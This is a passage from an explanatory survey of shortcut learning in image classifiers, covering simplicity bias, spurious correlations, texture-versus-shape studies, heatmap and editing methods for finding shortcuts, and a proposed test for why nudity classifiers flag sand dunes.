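Making colour a stronger signal leaves the trained network less responsive to shape. They proved this for two classes and two features of unequal strength that interact slightly, in a very wide network whose output depends almost linearly on its weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof concerns the end of training and does not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way. The regression does show them shrinking, but only for two weights.

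Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When the classes curved around each other, a network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common precautions against overfitting did not change this.

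They compare this to learning chess from a book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A student who follows the arrows solves every position in the book and has no reason to study the game. They think the problem is that the network stops learning once it finds such a shortcut, rather than that it learns the shortcut at all. They add that this can be useful when the weaker features are accidents of the training data, because ignoring them protects the network from overfitting.

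Their tests on images are less clear-cut than the theory. In one, a network learned to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network was 91.1% accurate in training and 23.7% accurate in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so a network would have used it even without starvation.

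The other test was to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. A network trained in the standard way was right on 94.6% of all test images but only 40.4% of those in the group it did worst on. When the researchers changed the loss function to weaken the competition between features, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%. The network could evidently have learned to use much more information about hair than it did under standard training.

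### Why a few exceptions are not enough

Simplicity does not explain every case. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the easiest tasks on which standard training still picks up a misleading feature. In these tasks, the core feature always predicts the correct label, and a straight boundary on it is enough to separate the classes, while the misleading feature is sometimes wrong.

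Their simplest task has the same four kinds of image as the regression. Gradient descent on such data slowly approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and that boundary ignores colour. In the regression, the colour weight would settle near 1.47 while the shape weight kept growing. Nagarajan and colleagues proved how slowly this happens. After training for a time t,

contribution of colour / contribution of shape ≤ constant × ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t

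where p is the share of training images in which colour agrees with the label. They also proved a lower bound that shrinks just as slowly. Because t appears only inside a logarithm, halving the ratio means squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. In the regression, colour would still contribute about 15% as much as shape after a million steps. The early steps build the correlation into the weights, and by the time the exceptions could remove it, the pulls have become tiny.

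Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. To test it, they made two copies of a set of images and added a misleading feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. The duplicates added no new pictures, so they could not have made the core feature harder to learn. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the misleading feature than networks trained on the balanced set, with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

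In most collections a second effect, which they call a geometric skew, comes on top. The more varied a set of images is, the larger the weights a classifier needs to separate it using the core feature alone. Separating only the few exceptions takes much smaller weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using colour for the majority and adjusting the core weights just enough to get the exceptions right. Training tends towards small weights, so it chooses this combination. For linear classifiers, with the misleading feature at ±1, they proved that

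w_misleading ≥ 1 − 2 × √(‖w_exceptions‖ / ‖w_all‖)

where the two norms measure the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone and for all the images. If the exceptions need weights only 4% as large, the weight on the misleading feature is at least 0.6. Reversing that feature then changes an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify images that had cleared the boundary by the required minimum of 1.

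They also found that a classifier can fail even without a visible correlation in its training data. They tinted most of a collection of cat and dog photographs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. A network trained on these photographs was 20% or more less accurate when tested only on green ones. They traced the drop to a subtler correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Their main conclusion is that no single mechanism explains why classifiers fail under spurious correlations, even in the simplest tasks.

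### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

Making a network larger can worsen its errors on small groups, even though a larger network has room to learn both colour and shape. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using CelebA and Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. During training they counted errors on rare groups more heavily, so that each group mattered equally.

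On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images. Widening the network lowered its average error but raised its worst-group error above 60%. On Waterbirds, a small classifier had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while classifiers large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. Without the extra weight on rare groups in training, the worst-group error was high at every size.

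The large networks had made no errors on the rare groups during training. Sagawa and colleagues infer that these networks memorised those images, fitting each one by incidental details that do not recur elsewhere. They suggest that training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest images to memorise. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, colour gives the wrong label for 500 of them, and shape is unclear in 1,000. A network that uses colour has to memorise 500 images and one that uses shape has to memorise 1,000, so training would favour colour. A small network cannot memorise that many images and has to find a rule that works for both the common and the rare groups.

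Simulations supported this account. Larger models stopped doing worse when the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the misleading feature with noise. The researchers also proved the effect for a linear model under rather extreme conditions. If no more than about one training image in 2,000 is an exception and the core feature is much noisier than the misleading one, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small model can get less than a quarter wrong.

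A nudity classifier may therefore learn very little about deserts from a handful of desert photographs among its safe training pictures. A large network can memorise those photographs, perhaps by a cloud or a camel, and still flag a new picture of a dune as nudity. Perfect accuracy on the desert photographs it was trained on would be no evidence that it can classify new ones correctly.

### Texture against shape

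In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) also studied these preferences in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They then asked people and networks to assign each picture to one of 16 categories.

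The table shows how often each chose the shape, out of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither. There were many of these because some pictures were hard for both people and networks.

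Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training task caused the preference for texture. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, ranked the correct ImageNet category in its top five 70% of the time. The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting to make texture useless, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The patch network scored only 10% when trained on this version. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same images reached 79%, and in the test with conflicting cues it classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. The network's design had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

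Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflicting pictures give confused results because they force a choice between two cues. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from pictures one at a time and measured how much each removal hurt performance. By this measure, convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour, rather than on texture. Newer training methods and more recent designs, such as vision transformers and ConvNeXt, substantially reduce that dependence.

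The two findings are more similar than the titles suggest, because a piece of contour is also a local pattern that doesn't require the whole object. A dune's curved edge could mislead a network that relies on such pieces even if colour played no part. Burgert and colleagues also found that the main cue varies by field. Networks for everyday photographs rely most on shape, those for satellite images rely more on texture, and those for medical images emphasise colour. We therefore can't infer from ImageNet results which cue a nudity classifier uses.

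### Core features that the final layer underuses

A network's predictions can follow the shortcut even when its earlier layers also detect the core feature. The final layer of an image classifier usually computes a weighted sum, like the one in the regression, of the features that the earlier layers extract. If shape is one of those features but has a small weight, changing only the final weights should make the classifier use it.

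*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) measured this by refitting only the final layer of a trained network on a set of images with groups of equal size. On Waterbirds, the new layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a network with standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained specifically to do well on the worst group went from 90.6% to 90.0%. The special training had evidently improved the final layer's weights but added little to the features learned by the earlier layers. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat standard training by more than one or two percentage points once both had a refitted final layer.

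Much of the performance on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet. Fitting a final layer to it already gave 88.2%, and training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. A network that started from random weights was not competitive. A larger ImageNet collection includes many of the bird species as categories. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of whether networks learn core features under a spurious correlation. The other image datasets benefited more from training on their own images.

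This helps reconcile the result with theories that predict the opposite. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a small convolutional network and proves that it learns the spurious feature rapidly but barely learns the core feature. A pretrained network, by contrast, has many useful features before it is trained on the misleading data. Yahoo's engineers also started from an ImageNet network, so open_nsfw may well contain features that distinguish a dune from a body, even if it gives some deserts high scores.

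Sagawa and colleagues' larger networks did worse on rare groups, but the larger networks in these experiments did not. Networks with higher average accuracy usually also had higher worst-group accuracy after the refit. These results are compatible because many of the larger networks here had better pretraining and all of them had a final layer fitted to balanced groups. An exception was an X-ray dataset of collapsed lungs, where refitting the final layer often brought little improvement, apparently because the network had already weighted its features well.

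### When more data or longer training helps

Theorists have recently tried to establish when a model stops relying on a shortcut during training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. That description consists of a rule and a list of corrections for the images the rule gets wrong. A complex rule takes longer to describe than a simple one but needs fewer corrections.

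With the regression's numbers, the colour rule needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per image. If a rule that recognises bodies takes 10,000 bits more to describe, the colour rule gives the shorter total description up to about 35,000 images, and the body rule does beyond that. More data therefore helps against simple shortcuts, provided it includes exceptions to them. Marty and colleagues also identify the reverse case, in which the misleading cue is complex and a smaller dataset keeps the network from learning it. On partly artificial data, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

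*When Data Imbalance Helps* finds that the process that weakens the training signal for the core feature also has a benefit. Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, images that agree with it contribute little, so the exceptions make up a larger share of the remaining signal. In the regression, the exceptions supply 5% of the pull on shape at the start and 50% once colour is fitted. The paper argues that this shift can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in a sufficiently capable network. But the total pull on shape has fallen by four fifths, so the benefit appears only if training continues long enough.

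Researchers agree less about the role of the training algorithm. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features, which compete for influence. If so, training on all the images at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. But small batches are already standard practice, and when Shah and colleagues tried different batch sizes, their networks still used only the simple feature, so the assumption may not describe those networks well.

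*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises other research that traces the bias to the network's design. In those studies, even networks with random weights tended to compute simple functions, and deeper networks relied more on easily available features. If the design is the main cause, changing the batch size would do little to prevent shortcuts.

The result of the experiment with digits and photographs is also less final than it seemed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the same pairs, treating the highest-ranked components of what a network learns as its most important features. It reports that, with this approach, networks generally do respond to the cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had found no such response with larger networks, ensembles or training against altered images.

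## How to find out which pattern a classifier uses

The easiest way to check for a shortcut is to count errors separately for each group of images. An investigator who suspects that a nudity classifier relies on skin-like colour can run it on harmless pictures with and without that colour and compare the false positive rates. This requires only the classifier's outputs, so it works even on a closed commercial service. But like worst-group accuracy, it covers only properties that someone has thought to label. It also doesn't show which property causes the errors. If a classifier flags 15% of deserts and 1% of other landscapes, something about deserts misleads it, but deserts differ from other landscapes in colour, smoothness and outline, and any of these could be responsible.

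### Heatmaps

Grad-CAM is a common way to make heatmaps, like those in Leu and colleagues' audit, for convolutional networks. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where each filter has produced a coarse map of the places it responded to. It calculates how much the class score would rise if each filter's map became slightly stronger, and uses the average as that filter's weight. Then it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

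heatmap = max(0, Σ weightₖ × mapₖ)

Masking methods such as RISE need only the classifier's score, while Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internal numbers. RISE hides random parts of the picture, records the score, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's importance is the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. The method is slow. A picture full of holes is also unlike most training pictures, so the holes themselves may change the score.

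Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a related method, LIME, which fits a simple formula to approximate the classifier's output on images similar to one picture. To test whether LIME helps people notice a shortcut, they built a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

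The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the predictions again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

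Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts, relied on the questioners' facial expressions. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a classifier's score f(x) among the pixels so that the shares R add up to it:

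Σ Rₚ = f(x)

One study compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were highly accurate. For horses, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a line, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing it.

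The heatmap suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and editing the pictures confirmed it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The tag was easy to recognise because it occupied one corner and had nothing to do with horses. A heatmap of a dune would probably mark the slope, which has the colour, the smooth shading and the curved edge. The heatmap would show that this part of the picture mattered, but not which of these properties the classifier used.

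### Clustering the heatmaps

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps with equal care, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them by similarity with a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It makes a heatmap for every picture of a class and sorts the heatmaps into clusters, which a person then interprets. For the older classifier's horse pictures, this produced four clusters: a horse and rider, a source tag in upright pictures, a source tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

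SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to recognise horses properly. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

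Clustering heatmaps works best when a cue appears in a recognisable place. If a nudity classifier relied on skin-like colour, its heatmaps might mark skin in one picture, sand in another and a table in a third, and the shapes of the marked areas would have little in common.

### Edits that change one thing

An investigator can test whether a property causes a decision by changing only that property of the picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this for backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on pictures of the nine classes.

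| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The second row is the control for the visible traces that cutting and pasting leaves, which alone lower the ImageNet network's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Its accuracy on random backgrounds is 20 points lower than on the original pictures but 6 points lower than on the control, so the change of background accounts for only 6 points of the loss. For the other network, it accounts for 14 points.

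An average can hide severe individual failures. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background made it label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. However, the network also needed backgrounds to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly. A network can use background information without depending on it. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to extract more information from backgrounds alone, yet lose less accuracy when the background changed.

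Another useful test is to show the classifier an object on a plain background, but the choice of background can affect the result. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore used three backgrounds as controls: black, white, and random noise with the coarse and fine variation typical of photographs. It cut out the objects using existing outlines, but few moderation datasets have these.

### Searching for unknown patterns

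Edits require a hypothesis, and a large classifier may have hundreds of shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cases in which a misleading feature alone triggers the answer. They split each class score into components:

score(x) = Σ componentₗ(x) + constant

Each component captures one way the training pictures of that class vary. For hummingbirds, one component was high for pictures with a bird feeder, which made up 15% of the class. When the researchers altered a plain grey image to raise that component, a feeder appeared but no bird. This step needed a network trained to resist tiny changes meant to fool it, because an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise.

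A researcher looked at ten components per class, spending about 45 seconds on each class and 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the findings, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained. Networks classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also classified feeders as hummingbirds, even when the feeder had bees on it and "bee" was an available answer.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the features with real photographs. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 pictures that showed the feature without the object, and measured how well a network's score for the class separated these from pictures of the object. The network used to search for the features had an AUC of 0.630, where 1 is perfect separation, and three more accurate networks trained only on ImageNet had AUCs between 0.803 and 0.882. These figures do not measure how often such errors happen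 in practice, because the researchers kept a picture only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it.

Labeling a feeder as a hummingbird is called a spurious class extension, meaning that the classifier applies a label to things it doesn't belong to. Labeling sand dunes as nudity also fits this description.

Newer methods try to reduce the human work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a network links to a class although they rarely occur with it in unbiased pictures. Its examples include freight cars and hummingbirds. Other programs search for error slices, groups of similar images with unusually many errors. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), earlier programs mostly looked for clusters in a network's embeddings or for combinations of listed attributes. GH-ESD instead uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, a vision-language model to find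 matching cases, and a statistical test to check whether errors are more common among them.

A search for error slices can find only groups that its image collection contains, so an investigator with no desert pictures would not discover a problem with deserts. Neuhaus and colleagues had a collection of nine million photographs, but it included few hummingbird feeders, so they had to look for more on Flickr.

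### When nobody suspects the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps are a general way to discover shortcuts, as the wolf and horse examples suggested. They planted shortcuts in networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, they put it in pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the network now assigned to the class trained with the signal. They called this share the spurious score, and treated networks that scored above 0.85 as faulty and those below 0.1 as sound.

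The researchers then compared heatmaps on a similarity scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. An ideal heatmap for a faulty network would mark only the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against this ideal, so investigators could use them to confirm a shortcut they already suspected, but none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

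The false alarms are more worrying. For dog pictures with a tag, the faulty network's heatmaps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for similarity to the ideal, while those from the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. A person who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network used it.

Adebayo and colleagues also examined the case where an investigator has only untagged pictures, and concluded that the heatmaps give no sign of the fault. The numbers support this less clearly, since three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the two networks, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. But an investigator with a single network has no copy without the fault to compare it with.

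They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions. The median was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has named, so it also depends on the user knowing what to look for.

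This is compatible with the wolf experiment, because snow is easy to see, many students had already thought of it, and the researchers had shown them two mistakes that pointed to it.

### Answers to the objection

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanation methods may work even when the shortcut is unknown. It compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, using one measure for all types of explanation. The blue padding is a more practical counterexample, because clustering found it even though Lapuschkin and colleagues had not suspected it.

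Another proposal is to examine whole datasets instead of single pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most earlier work for examining images one at a time without a statistical test. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches, which ordinary heatmaps had missed. The method requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

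*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested its method on sound recordings by planting five misleading sounds in the training data. The classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these and described the fourth too vaguely, as a continuous sound instead of wind. It raised no false alarms. It is unknown whether the method works as well on images.

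A single classifier may use a misleading property in several ways. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this possibility by comparing three networks: the one under investigation, one that learned the same task from balanced groups, and one that learned to recognise the suspected property. For each picture, they divide all three heatmaps into a grid and rank the squares by importance. Squares where the first network's ranking matches the third's, beyond what the second's can explain, count as evidence of a shortcut. They then sort the pictures into groups with similar evidence.

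One method was tested on networks that classify hair colour, trained on faces in which hair colour and gender were strongly linked. It found a group of pictures that showed mostly blond men, and the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures in that group. The method also ranked pictures by their risk of being misclassified. Across five datasets, the riskiest fifth of the pictures contained clearly more than a fifth of the errors.

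This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the investigator must name the suspected property and have balanced training data for it. Achara and colleagues suggest searching for error slices first to find candidate properties. They also found that cues spread across a whole picture, such as colour calibration, are difficult to isolate by location. Skin-like colour in a desert photograph would pose the same difficulty, so image edits are a better choice for the dune case.

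### A test for the dune error

An outsider could test any nudity classifier that returns a score, using five sets of pictures:

- 400 deserts without people, from many photographers and with duplicates removed
- 400 snowdrifts, which are smooth and curved but not skin-coloured
- 400 sand-coloured brick walls, which are rough and have straight edges
- 400 other landscapes, for the ordinary false positive rate
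- 400 lawful photographs of nude adults, to check that the edits leave real nudity recognisable

If the classifier flags none of the 400 deserts, it probably flags fewer than 0.75% of such pictures in general, so the dune error is rare or absent. If it flags deserts clearly more often than other landscapes, editing the pictures can help show why. Tinting a picture blue removes the skin-like colour but keeps the brightness. Adding coarse grain removes the smoothness but keeps the average colour and the outline. Cutting the picture into small tiles and shuffling them breaks up the long curves but keeps the colour and most of the smoothness.

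| Picture | Colour rule | Smooth-texture rule | Curve rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, unedited | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Desert, tinted blue | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Desert, with coarse grain | flagged | passed | flagged |
| Desert, tiles shuffled | flagged | flagged | passed |
| Snowdrift, unedited | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Snowdrift, recoloured as sand | flagged | flagged | flagged |
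| Sand-coloured brick wall | flagged | passed | passed |

Suppose the classifier flags 60 desert photos. If it still flags 6 after the blue tint, 54 after the grain and 50 after the shuffling, colour is the main cause. Recolouring the snowdrift photos to match sand should then produce many new flags. The share of previously passed snowdrift photos that the classifier now flags is Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score, applied to sand colour.

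Each edit needs a control like Xiao's pasted backgrounds. For the tint, the investigator could recolour the deserts from one skin-like shade to another. If this removes as many flags as the blue tint does, the cause is the editing rather than the loss of skin colour. For the tiles, shuffling the ordinary landscapes would show whether the new seams affect the score. The snowdrifts and brick walls provide a further check because they are unedited. Comparing the scores of all 400 deserts is also better than following only the flagged ones, since a picture just above the threshold can drop below it after almost any change.

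A classifier may combine properties. Fleck and Forsyth's filter required both skin-like colour and smoothness, so either the tint or the grain edit would stop it from marking sand as skin. A classifier that accepts either colour or curves would still flag a desert after any single edit. Testing all eight combinations of the three edits on each picture would reveal this. If the classifier still flags the picture after all three edits, the cause is something else, such as an empty scene with no clothes or furniture.

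If the result points to colour, the nude photographs help to interpret it. If the classifier still flags nudes after the blue tint, it can recognise bodies without skin colour, and colour misleads it mainly when no body is present. If it stops flagging the nudes too, it either depends on colour throughout or does not work on blue pictures. Shifting the hue in small steps would help to separate these explanations, because a classifier that depends on colour should stop flagging pictures at about the point where the hue leaves the range of human skin.

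Developers who can retrain the classifier could check whether the protocol works. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does this for explanation methods by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and training a separate classifier at each step. A good method should show the classifier relying less on real content as the block becomes more common. For the dune test, developers could remove deserts from the safe training pictures in steps and see whether the effect of the blue tint grows.

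### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the fault

An ordinary test misses shortcuts because its images usually come from the same source as the training images. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the same problem with text. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it learned cues such as author names and message headers. Its accuracy was 94.0% on test messages from the same collection but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words, a second version scored 88.6% on the test messages and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

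Equal test scores can be just as misleading. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out images from the training source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of how well it classified the pixelated images.

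The copies also made different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 24.5% for ordinary test pictures of the same kinds of object. The copies' overall accuracy varied much less on ObjectNet than on the pixelated pictures, so the amount of variation depends on how the pictures are changed.

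D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure. In a structural failure, a classifier does better on the training data by using the misleading cue, as they think happened with the ink beside moles, so every copy should have roughly the same fault. With underspecification, several rules fit the training data equally well, and which one a copy learns depends partly on chance. Simplicity bias can also push all the copies towards colour, even when a rule based on bodies fits the training pictures just as well.

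Running the dune test on ten copies of a nudity classifier, each trained with a different seed, could help a developer tell these cases apart. If all ten flagged deserts, the developer should look for the cause in the training pictures or the training method. If only three did, the developer could release one of the other seven, but would have to repeat the test after every retraining, because the next copy might flag deserts even if its test accuracy were the same.

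## Repairing the data, and which errors remain

When a classifier flags something harmless, the obvious repair is to label pictures of that thing "safe" and train again. The maintainer of NSFWJS, the open-source classifier that flagged coffee cups as pornography, planned to do this but put other work first, so *False positives on Coffee cup images* doesn't show whether adding cups would have helped. The user who reported the cups had tried two of the classifier's networks and concluded that every available version made the mistake. The project's list of false positives on GitHub also has a thread called "Vegetables as porn?". In a description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, the underlying model's developers report training it on more than 60 gigabytes of data and reaching 93% accuracy, but neither figure would have revealed the problem with cups.

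In November 2025, FASHN AI's *[App & API] Improved Safety System to Reduce False Positives* (2025) announced a retrained version of the company's moderation system, based on a review of recent complaints. The company expected a noticeable improvement but gave no error rates, and it warned that some false alarms would remain for pictures of children, lingerie and swimwear.

### What a classifier learns from added dunes

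The regression with two weights shows what could go wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 95% of its training images. With the shape weight still at zero, the colour weight settled at 2.94, and the model gave every skin-coloured picture a 95% probability of showing nudity. Suppose the developer adds 100 dunes labelled safe to the original 1,000 training images, and the classifier can recognise sand through a third input, which is 1 if the picture shows sand and 0 if it doesn't.

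At first, training on the dunes lowers the colour weight and the sand weight equally, by about 0.086 per step. But colour still gives the right answer for 950 of the original images, and these push its weight back up as soon as it drops. No images push the sand weight back up, because none of the nudes in this example are on sand. With enough training, the colour weight returns to almost 2.94, and the classifier stops flagging the dunes only because it has learned an exception for sand. It still gives a clay pot of the same colour a 95% probability of being nudity.

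If the classifier could not recognise sand, the colour weight would settle at ln(950 / 150), or about 1.85, and both the dunes and the pot would get 86%. This is an improvement, but both would still be flagged. The classifier has to learn shape to pass them. The added dunes initially raise the pull on shape from 0.019 to about 0.035, which should help, but most of this increase disappears once the sand exception accounts for the dunes.

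If each of the 100 added pictures shows a different object, such as a pot, a loaf or a plank, training pushes the network towards an exception for any one object only a hundredth as strongly as it did towards the exception for sand. The push to change how the network uses colour and shape is as strong as before, because all 100 pictures contribute to it. A developer who wants to weaken the colour rule would therefore do better to add many kinds of skin-coloured object than many pictures of one kind. A large network might still memorise all 100, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks memorised their rare groups.

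The developer can tell these outcomes apart by testing on pictures kept out of training:

| Test pictures | Colour rule weakened | Exception for sand | Added pictures memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deserts | fewer flags | fewer flags | little change |
| Pottery, dough, wood | fewer flags | little change | little change |
| Nude adults on sand | still flagged | more often missed | still flagged |

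The change in false positives on pottery, dough and wood is the most useful measurement. It needs a control, because adding safe pictures of any kind can make a classifier less likely to flag anything. The control is another copy trained with 100 extra safe pictures that are not skin-coloured, with both thresholds set so that the two copies catch the same share of nudes. If the copy trained on dunes flags fewer pots than the control, the colour rule has weakened. No one appears to have published this comparison for a nudity classifier.

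*Stable but Wrong* (2026) used a similar control on an artificial shortcut, a small patch that a faulty network had linked to cars. Adding the patch to test pictures without cars changed the faulty network's answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for a sound network. The repair used correctly labelled pictures of other things with the patch and of cars without it. Fifty of these did better than fifty matched pictures without the patch for all five starting networks, by 0.146 on average. A small number of well-chosen counterexamples can therefore work, but the patch was the same in every picture, whereas skin-like colour appears with many different objects.

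### Looking for hard examples

Without waiting for complaints, developers can run the classifier on a large collection of safe pictures and add those with the highest nudity scores, called hard negatives, to the training set. This search can find kinds of error that nobody had thought of, but only if the collection contains pictures that trigger them.

Mislabelled pictures also tend to get the highest scores. A real nude labelled safe by accident will be near the top of the list, and giving it more influence in training would teach the classifier to pass nudity, so a person has to check the pictures first.

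Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, ranked the training examples in ten datasets by difficulty and trained new classifiers on only part of each dataset. One difficulty score, EL2N, measures how far a trained network's probabilities are from the correct label. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 40% gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest 40%. The hardest pictures included more of the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.

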